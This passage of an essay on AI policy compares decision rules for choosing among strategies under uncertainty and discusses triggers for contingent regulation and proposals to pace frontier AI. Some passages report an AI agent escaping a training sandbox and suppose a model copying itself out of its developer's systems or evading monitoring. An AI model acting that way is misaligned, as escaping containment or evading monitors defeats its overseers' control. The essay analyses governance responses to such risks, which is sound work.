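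One of the researchers largely accepted the first point, agreeing that the grid gives the best strategy for someone who already knows the difficulty and the timeline, and that a full calculation with probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more often. But he added that a half-successful moratorium could make careful developers lose their lead and let somebody else build the catastrophic system. On Strategic Advantage, he argued that the main question is whether one central project is safer than letting dangerous AI spread, whichever country runs it.

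Readers also disagreed about whether a moratorium could work. One thought it would require government control of every personal computer, because better algorithms would soon make large data centres unnecessary. Another replied that governments could control AI chips much as they control pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. The sceptic answered that some pseudoephedrine still gets through. That is tolerable for a drug, but one leak of a sufficiently dangerous AI system could kill most of humanity. How much this matters depends on how long superintelligence would need thousands of chips, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans algorithmic research.

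### Choosing without knowing the scenario

The first objection shows why a grid of winners isn't enough. It gives the best strategy in each cell but not how much better it is, and someone who doesn't know which cell is real needs to know the size of the differences. Suppose we ignore timelines and invent some scores, where 0 is a catastrophe and 100 is an excellent future:

| Strategy | Easy alignment | Middling | Hard |
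|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative Development** | 90 | 45 | 10 |
| **Strategic Advantage** | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| **Global Moratorium** | 50 | 45 | 40 |

Each strategy scores highest in a different scenario. A cautious government might compare only the strategies' worst scores, which are 10, 5 and 40, and choose the moratorium because its worst score is the highest. Under this rule, called max-min, it would still choose the moratorium if Cooperative Development scored a million in the easy scenario. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes the rule's advice as often too conservative.

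Another rule uses regret, the difference between the score a strategy gets and the best score available in the same scenario. If u(a, s) is the score of strategy a in scenario s, its regret is

r(a, s) = max<sub>b</sub> u(b, s) − u(a, s)

where b ranges over all the strategies. Cooperative Development has regrets of 0, 15 and 30. Strategic Advantage has 25, 0 and 35, and the moratorium has 40, 15 and 0. A government that wants the smallest maximum regret therefore chooses Cooperative Development, since 30 is less than 35 or 40. The moratorium does badly by this rule because it gives up so much if alignment turns out to be easy.

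Expected value is the insurer's method of weighting each result by its probability, here p(s):

V(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) u(a, s)

With equal probabilities, Cooperative Development wins. If the middling scenario has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, Strategic Advantage wins.

A fourth approach is what Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be acceptable, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Which strategy this favors depends on the threshold for an acceptable outcome. At 40, only the moratorium passes in all three scenarios. At 60, Strategic Advantage passes in two and Cooperative Development in one. At 80, only Cooperative Development passes, and only when alignment is easy.

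| Rule | Cooperative | Advantage | Moratorium | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best worst case** | 10 | 5 | 40 | Moratorium |
| **Smallest maximum regret** | 30 | 35 | 40 | Cooperative |
| **Equal weights** | 48.3 | 43.3 | 45 | Cooperative |
| **Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1** | 46 | 55 | 45 | Advantage |
| **Scenarios scoring at least 40** | 2 | 2 | 3 | Moratorium |
| **Scenarios scoring at least 60** | 1 | 2 | 0 | Advantage |
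| **Scenarios scoring at least 80** | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cooperative |

Three people could therefore agree on every number in the original table and still choose three different strategies. To choose, they also have to decide something the table doesn't include, either how cautious to be or how likely each scenario is.

A study can also combine decision rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected value for uncertain quantities within each climate model, but minimises the maximum regret across models because there is no strong consensus on how likely each is to be right. The resulting policy cuts emissions faster. A study of AI strategy could similarly use, for example, probabilities for the growth in chip production and regret for the difficulty of alignment.

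### How the division into scenarios changes the answer

Suppose an analyst splits the "hard" scenario into two, one in which alignment requires an entirely new kind of AI and one in which it is impossible, and each strategy scores the same in both. The split adds no information about the strategies, but with four equally weighted scenarios, hard alignment counts for half of the total instead of a third. The averages become 38.75 for Cooperative Development, 33.75 for Strategic Advantage and 43.75 for the moratorium, which moves the moratorium ahead of Cooperative Development.

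The analyst could prevent this by splitting the original third between the two new scenarios, but would then need a reason to give hard alignment a third. Equal weights were attractive because they seemed to need no justification.

Copying a scenario's column doesn't change the max-min or regret results, but adding a different kind of scenario can. Suppose the new scenario combines hard alignment with governments that cheat on the moratorium, and Cooperative Development scores 10 while the other two strategies score 5 each. The moratorium's worst score falls from 40 to 5, and max-min now picks Cooperative Development. Much of the moratorium's appeal to cautious people therefore depends on whether the analysis includes a scenario in which the moratorium fails.

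Regret also depends on which strategies are listed. A fourth strategy that scored 60 if alignment is hard and 0 otherwise would have a maximum regret of 90, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it would raise the best available score in the hard scenario, increasing the maximum regret of Cooperative Development to 50 and of Strategic Advantage to 55. The moratorium's maximum regret would stay at 40, so the moratorium would become the choice. Leaving a strategy out of a typology can therefore change the choice among the others, even if the missing strategy is a bad one.

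### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a method around the turn of the millennium that replaces a handful of scenarios with hundreds or thousands. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, presents it as a way to use computers for better decisions rather than better predictions. The analysts begin with four lists:

- Uncertainties are things the decision-maker can't control. For AI, they might include the number of secret laboratories and the speed at which algorithms improve.
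- Levers are actions the decision-maker could take, such as chip tracking, licences or money for safety research.
- Relationships connect these to results. For example, a model needs some rule for how companies respond to a licence.
- Measures show how well things turn out, for instance in lives, income or the concentration of power.

A computer then simulates a proposed plan under many combinations of the uncertainties, and analysts search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. A useful description of these conditions covers most of the failures, includes few successes and is short enough for people to understand. Analysts can then change the plan, simulate it again and show decision-makers the trade-offs. This method identifies the important scenarios by testing a plan, whereas the Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios before anyone had a policy to test.

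*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The agency had not considered climate change. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures RAND simulated, meaning that its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate.

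Three of the six uncertainties explained the failures, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 per cent, the share reaching underground supplies had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. Checking the plan every five years and correcting it when a shortage looked likely reduced the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years reduced them to 25. The agency chose this version, and even local people who doubted climate change accepted it.

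The method can also account for political uncertainty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government guaranteed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to continue the guarantee, which it renewed. RAND's analysis varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay to property owners without insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. RAND found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

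The same backward search can be applied to the invented scores for AI. Strategic Advantage has a higher expected value than the moratorium whenever the probability of hard alignment is below 30 per cent. Cooperative Development has a higher expected value than the moratorium whenever easy alignment is more than three quarters as likely as hard alignment, regardless of the probability of the middle scenario. People who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree on whether they are above or below these thresholds.

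### Robust decision making for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full study of this kind for AI strategy. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where RAND uses the method. Supporters have proposed simulations of AI companies, regulators and the public, but these remain outlines rather than working models.

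*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies need this kind of stress test. These policies focus on preventing disasters and cover little of what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Its example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

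Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do and when. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. A registry would need no simulation, so a government could start one soon. It would show whether the plans are compatible, but not whether they would work.

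A simulation for superintelligence would face much greater obstacles, the worst being how to model the relationships between variables. The water agency's model could use existing knowledge of rain, pipes and prices, but nobody has observed how a superintelligent system responds to containment or how governments behave when one exists. As with Ross and Ross's simulations, running thousands of futures wouldn't reveal a mistake common to all of them.

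Rivals also respond to a strategy. If the United States nationalises its AI companies, China may speed up its own AI development in response. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the two countries as a series of moves by each. A simulation could include such moves, but its results would then depend heavily on assumptions about what each side wants and knows.

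Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Governments are similarly unsure how capable AI has to be before it becomes dangerous. A model that ignored the effect of this uncertainty on cooperation would probably make both Cooperative Development and the moratorium look too easy.

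The water agency could also correct its plan every five years, which prevented most of the failures, but a government that lost control of superintelligence might not get a second attempt. The list of uncertainties could also omit the most important one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, note that searching widely for possible futures reduces this problem but inevitably leaves some unawareness.

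These obstacles are smaller for the years before superintelligence. The insurance study had no good theory of how future Congresses would behave, so it tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100 per cent. Analysts could do the same for chip smuggling or companies' compliance with a licence. Modelling whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre seems quite feasible, and the results would help show whether a moratorium could hold.

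### Can a government do without probabilities?

Some supporters of these methods think expected-value reasoning fails altogether under deep uncertainty. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* argues that it is virtually useless because there are no agreed probabilities to put into it. *How to think about an uncertain future* argues, more narrowly, that expected value is suitable for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them but is often the wrong tool for long-range decisions.

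The usual reply is that refusing to state probabilities only hides them. A government that accepts the invented scores and prefers Cooperative Development to the moratorium is acting as if easy alignment were at least three quarters as likely as hard alignment. If it believes alignment is almost certainly hard, its choice is difficult to defend. Stating the probability would let others dispute it.

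The reply also applies to counts of simulated futures. If an analyst considers every possible way of dividing 100 per cent probability among the three scenarios and weights these divisions equally, Cooperative Development has the highest expected value in about 46 per cent of them, the moratorium in 36 per cent and Strategic Advantage in 18 per cent. Cooperative Development then looks the most robust. Weighting the divisions equally is itself a probability judgement, even though it appears not to assume that any scenario is likelier than another. An analyst who gave more weight to the divisions in which alignment is probably hard could make the moratorium look the most robust.

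Mogensen and Thorstad raise this concern about robustness in general, though they suggest it may be answerable. They also ask why a government should settle for a robust option that is good enough when it could look for the best one and still take robustness into account. Their possible defence compares settling for good enough, or satisficing, to approval voting. A strategy gets one vote from each scenario in which its result is acceptable, and the strategy with the most votes wins. The analogy is helpful, but splitting a scenario in two gives it a second vote, so the difficulty with equal weights returns.

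The argument against expected value is strongest against false precision, but a government can use a range of probabilities instead of one exact figure. If its advisers agreed only that the chance of hard alignment was between 35 and 60 per cent, it could still reject Strategic Advantage, because using the invented scores, the moratorium would have a higher expected value than Strategic Advantage throughout that range. To choose between the moratorium and Cooperative Development, it would also need a view on how likely easy alignment was. If the range for hard alignment were 10 to 50 per cent, it couldn't even reject Strategic Advantage, and research that narrowed the range might be more useful than another set of scenarios.

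## RAND's and Anthropic's sorting of policies by when to adopt them

A government that can't agree on probabilities can adopt the robust options now and hold back the contingent ones until there is evidence that it needs them. Each contingent option needs a trigger, an observable event or measurement agreed in advance as the signal to adopt or reconsider it.

### Policies for any timeline and policies for one

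Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sort policies for RAND by when to adopt them. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Prediction markets point to the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The latest large survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic draft most of the text under human direction. This is awkward because those companies have a stake in the subject, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

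The policies they consider robust are technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AI transformed the world in 2030 or 2050, or did so through some quite different technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not coming soon.

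Almost all the policies on the robust list are ways to gather information or communicate, and none of them sets rules about what anyone may build.

Some people think a government should plan for the shortest timeline, because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. If AGI came in 2050, a country that had started preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for testing and skilled staff, but it could still use them. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Badly designed rules favour big companies that can afford to comply, hinder open models and may weaken AI tools for defence, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. The argument for preparing early can also justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for actions that help on either timeline. A strict licence for frontier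 models isn't one of these, so a government still has to decide when to impose it.

### Different evidence for different policies

AI affects the world in stages. Someone demonstrates a capability, people put it to use, and eventually it changes society. These stages may be years apart, so Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to its own evidence:

- **Security policy** should respond to demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so officials need to test it before release. They should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
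- **Innovation policy** should continue whatever the forecasts. Research, training and computing infrastructure take years to pay off, and it is wasteful to stop and restart them whenever expectations change.
- **Economic policy** can respond to observed effects, such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity.

The advice on innovation is the most debatable. Support for computing infrastructure may be sensible on any timeline, but its value also depends on how hard alignment is. SammyDMartin and colleagues concluded that only a moratorium helps if alignment is hard and AI is close. In that case, public money for bigger data centres would make matters worse. A policy that is robust to one uncertainty can still depend on another, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the uncertainty.

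Sarma and colleagues acknowledge an exception in economic policy. Retraining programmes, portable benefits and funding for better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so ministers can't wait for job losses before building the payment system, though they can wait before increasing payments.

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to be concrete. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such signs automatically set off a fixed response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered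 tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically.

One of their own indicators supports the warning. In early 2026 they placed the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September an OpenAI model had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier. An automatic rule tied to that test would have been triggered within months. It isn't obvious what the rule should have done, because skill at mathematics is not in itself dangerous.

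A trigger that only starts a discussion has the opposite weakness. The policy's earlier opponents can oppose it again, and they can now also dispute the threshold.

### Riding out the race

In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a whole strategy that is meant to be robust. They worry about an all-out race in which each country believes that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve.

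Frelinger and Mueller are inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best known was the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, which left an enemy with little to gain by striking first. If the United States could similarly survive a period in which a rival had better AI, it would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to hurry.

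The strategy is in tension with the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which works only if each power can sabotage the other's projects. If a data centre can withstand sabotage, a rival that fears what is being built there can't stop it. The strategy is fairly robust to who gets AGI and when, but much less robust to how difficult alignment is. Stronger defences against China would give limited protection against an American system that escaped its makers' control, and the strategy doesn't change the pace of AI development.

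### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic has gone further than RAND in matching specific policies to conditions. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy researchers, by the level of AI-driven economic disruption they suit.

| Disruption | Ideas |
|---|---|
| **Nearly any, including modest** | Grants for training at work, tax changes that favour keeping and retraining staff, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power |
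| **Moderate, with measurable job losses and lower wages** | Help for workers displaced by AI, taxes on computing power or on the text that AI generates |
| **Fast, with possibly dramatic job losses** | National funds that own stakes in AI, a value-added tax, a low-rate tax on business wealth |

The top row contains the robust options, and the other two rows contain the contingent ones. Some of the ideas include specific amounts. Employers that create formal trainee positions might get $10,000 a year, and the programme for displaced workers might start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of jobs lost.

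The value-added tax is oddly placed, since 37 of the 38 OECD members already have one. It is in the bottom row because it would be a big change for the United States, the only member without one. The grouping therefore seems to mix how bad things are with how hard a policy would be to pass.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how it sorts these policies. It sells AI that may displace workers, and it needs the data centres that faster permits would allow. It puts faster permits among the policies for nearly all scenarios, but reserves taxes that would reduce its revenue and profits for a scenario that may never occur. Anthropic acknowledges the effect on its earnings and says the taxes deserve serious study anyway, but calling a policy contingent makes it easy to postpone.

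In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework of its own, with the American unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Measures |
|---|---|
| **About 5 per cent** | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that redeploy workers, training grants, better job matching |
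| **About 10 per cent** | Expanded unemployment insurance, support for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules and incentives to slow the displacement of workers |
| **Above historical peaks** | Income support that can last for years and moves towards a common minimum, public money for work such as care and teaching, possible new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, possible basic income or public stakes in AI |

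Anthropic also wants better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to interpret them, and modern systems for paying benefits, all of which it considers useful in any scenario. For the top level, it lists candidate taxes and forms of redistribution but isn't ready to recommend any of them.

Taxes on AI use moved from the moderate scenario in October to the most extreme one in June. This isn't strictly a change of position, because the October list collected other people's ideas, but the move does suit Anthropic. Other parts of the framework suit it less. The framework proposes that the investment accounts could receive shares in AI companies, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $350 million for economic research and a fellowship programme. At 10 per cent unemployment, Anthropic would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they bind every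 firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

Anthropic expects to withdraw some of the milder measures if things get much worse. A policy that ties income to employment can help people through a temporary shock, but it becomes an obstacle if most of the jobs are gone permanently. The unemployment rate isn't enough to tell which is happening, since it could be 10 per cent in either case.

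### Unemployment as a trigger

The top threshold is vague because Anthropic doesn't say whether it means the 2020 peak in American unemployment, nearly 15 per cent, or the 1933 peak, about 25 per cent. The threshold of 10 per cent is clear but not specific to AI. The United States reached it in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, when longer unemployment benefits were useful but slowing the use of AI would not have helped.

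A greater problem is that AI could change the economy enormously without causing much unemployment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, models three scenarios for 2030. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, though people don't use it for all of that half, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work better than people, probably because it has helped to improve itself. The figures below for workers' total income are output multiplied by workers' share of it.

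| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Workers' share | Workers' total income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | Within the historical range |
| **Substantial** | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | Within the historical range |
| **Extreme** | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | Beyond typical recessions |

Workers as a group earn almost the same in all three scenarios, although the economy is $10 trillion larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, knowledge workers' pay stagnates and workers' share of income falls noticeably, but the unemployment rate barely reflects either change. Anthropic also surveyed more than 10,000 Americans about their expectations of AI. The typical answers implied unemployment of around 5 per cent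 in 2030, the lowest of Anthropic's three levels.

Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of income, but it gives no thresholds for them. A second trigger could fill this gap. For example, a trigger set to activate when labour's share fell below 57 per cent would do so in the substantial scenario but not in the modest one. The model leaves out ordinary recessions, government policy and highly capable robots, so it is not a sound basis for choosing the exact figure.

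### How early a trigger has to be

Anthropic puts the investment accounts at the lowest level of its framework because they need time to grow, even though they would do little for anyone who lost a job soon. If investments return 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,900 after 20. People may not need the money until unemployment is extreme, but by then it would be too late for new accounts to grow much. The trigger for a contingent policy therefore has to be based on when someone must begin the work, if that is earlier than when people need the policy.

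The gap between the two dates matters more for dangerous capabilities, because they can grow exponentially. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, testers need two months to measure it, and a legislature needs 14 months to pass a law and bring it into force. The whole process takes 16 months, or four doublings, during which the capability grows 2⁴ = 16 times. The trigger must therefore sit at one sixteenth of the dangerous level. In general, if D is the dangerous level, T the total delay and d the doubling time, the trigger belongs at

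D × 2<sup>−T/d</sup>

Fourteen months is not a pessimistic figure, since New York's RAISE Act takes about a year just to go into effect after the governor's signature.

For example, if the dangerous level is AI that can complete a two-week software project, or about 80 hours of expert work, the trigger would be a five-hour task. METR's estimate for the best AI had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubled every four months, it would pass 80 hours around January 2027, but a law that legislators began to draft in February 2026 would not apply until April 2027.

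The table shows where the trigger should be set, as a percentage of the dangerous level, under different assumptions. The last row assumes that officials need two months to measure the capability and one month to put an existing law into effect.

| | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure, then legislate (16 months)** | 2.5% | 6% | 21% |
| **Measure instantly, then legislate (14 months)** | 4% | 9% | 25% |
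| **Measure, then activate an existing law (3 months)** | 50% | 59% | 74% |

Passing the law in advance helps far more than faster testing, which makes only a small difference. The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows exactly. If a government planned for four months and the true figure was three, AI would reach the dangerous level four months before the law applied. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, so a government could make the same kind of error. Measurement may also get slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

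A very early trigger also has drawbacks. An AI system at a sixteenth of the dangerous level looks harmless, and its makers can truthfully say that it has hurt nobody. If progress then slows, as in the British government's Slow Burn scenario, the law will have been unnecessary. Waiting for a trigger that low is also hardly different from legislating now.

A legislature can avoid most of this by passing a contingent policy early and leaving it dormant. The statute could provide for hiring the inspectors, define their powers, and let a named official activate those powers once testers reported that AI had crossed the threshold. It could also expire after a few years if nobody had used it. This is closer to a trip wire than Sarma and colleagues would like, but the official could still decide that the threshold was wrong.

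A fully automatic trigger is easier to defend for unemployment benefits than for stopping a company's AI work. Since 1970, a US programme has extended benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers can activate late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state. Governments have measured unemployment for decades, and paying benefits for a few weeks too long does limited harm. Nobody has comparable experience in measuring dangerous AI, and stopping a company's work by mistake would be expensive.

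Passing a law early helps only if someone can carry it out. During the pandemic, many states took months to implement emergency benefits because their computer systems were old. A dormant law on AI would have the same weakness if it created an inspection office but gave it no staff or access to the companies.

Governments could also gain time if AI improved more slowly. If the capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the same 16 months would allow only two doublings, and governments could set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level.

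### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI companies pace themselves in roughly this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November 2026 that Jakub Pachocki had proposed common limits on AI development. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This reverses the trigger, because companies stop at each limit until progress in safety lets them continue.

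Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability is set as a minimum perplexity.

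Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during training, which removes most of the delay for testing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that it has tracked progress well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also registers improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computation would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to computation for this reason, though he doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides some evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reporting that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

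On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

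Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures for loss, but he raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out with his numbers:

- **It misses part of the training.** After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
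- **Companies could game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss got worse but the model did not, at almost no cost.
- **It could make AI less safe.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give AI unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is the most convincing of these points because it is a real case of the measure ranking two models in the wrong order. However, Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress outside the first stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four problems he named. The others are that companies' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity is only loosely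 related to tests anyone could act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He also wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's case is stronger against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal.

Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure. They say a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text poorly. They would still welcome a simple limit on perplexity, though they think other ways of pacing AI would be better.

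Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability. These additions would close some of the gaps but bring back part of the delay, because testers would have to wait for a finished model before examining it.

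Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of computing power goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, since companies would have good reason to disguise their research, but they think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. An advantage of their limit is that nobody has to know which level of capability is dangerous.

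### What triggered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back training without any such agreement. According to Constantin, an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for training, and OpenAI responded in September by suspending both the training and the evaluation of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

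OpenAI was therefore responding to an event, while Anthropic was acting on its own judgement. By these accounts, neither company stopped because a measurement had crossed a threshold it had agreed with anyone else.

An escape is a clear signal that can be recognised without a scale of capability, but it comes only after containment has failed. With superintelligence, a company might not get the chance to pause afterwards. A company can use its own judgement to act earlier, but outsiders can't predict or enforce that judgement, and a company under more financial pressure might judge differently. The time gained may also be short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is too short to help a legislature that needs 14 months.

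Companies could still agree in advance on how to respond to an escape. For example, if any participating company's AI broke out of its sandbox, all of them could stop their largest training runs for two weeks while outsiders investigated. This would spread the burden of pausing, and OpenAI complained that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But it would also give every company a strong reason to hide its own escapes or call them something else. The agreement would therefore need inspectors with good access, or employees willing to report escapes.

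## The AI Futures Project's test of policies in detailed stories

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tests policies with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. People who propose a policy write a plausible story in which somebody tries it and the world is better for it. If they can't write that story without a stroke of luck or an unusually cooperative rival, the policy has a weakness. Imagining a company the morning after an AI escapes, for example, makes the temptation to hide the escape obvious.

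### How the test works

At each step of the story, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defines equilibrium as a situation where every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story could gain by cheating on a treaty, the writer has to let it cheat or explain why it doesn't. Readers can then change the assumptions, for example by supposing alignment is much harder than the writer expects, or that the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator.

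The group's main example is liability. In this scenario, Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. In 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using its newest system to do AI research 50 times faster, but doesn't know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of its AI if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it stops. The law does little about either danger, because a court can't award damages after an AI takeover.

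The example is weaker evidence against liability than it seems, because the story begins so late. A company that had paid damages for several small accidents in 2026 might have had better safeguards by 2027. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could help against malicious use, or as one part of a larger package. It advises anyone proposing a modest policy to find a story in which the policy changes the outcome, and then ask how far that story departs from the most likely future.

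The group found another kind of weakness in its work while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI can outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would be much harder without a way to check compliance, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed their priorities for the real world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the technology isn't strictly necessary, because inspectors could visit the data centres and touch the chips to confirm they were cold. But idle chips earn nothing, so the crash programme would still make a pause much cheaper.

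The AI Futures Project expects the test to expose four other weaknesses:

- Some proposals only appeal to values that nobody opposes. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good, but the writer of a story has to work out who decides what.
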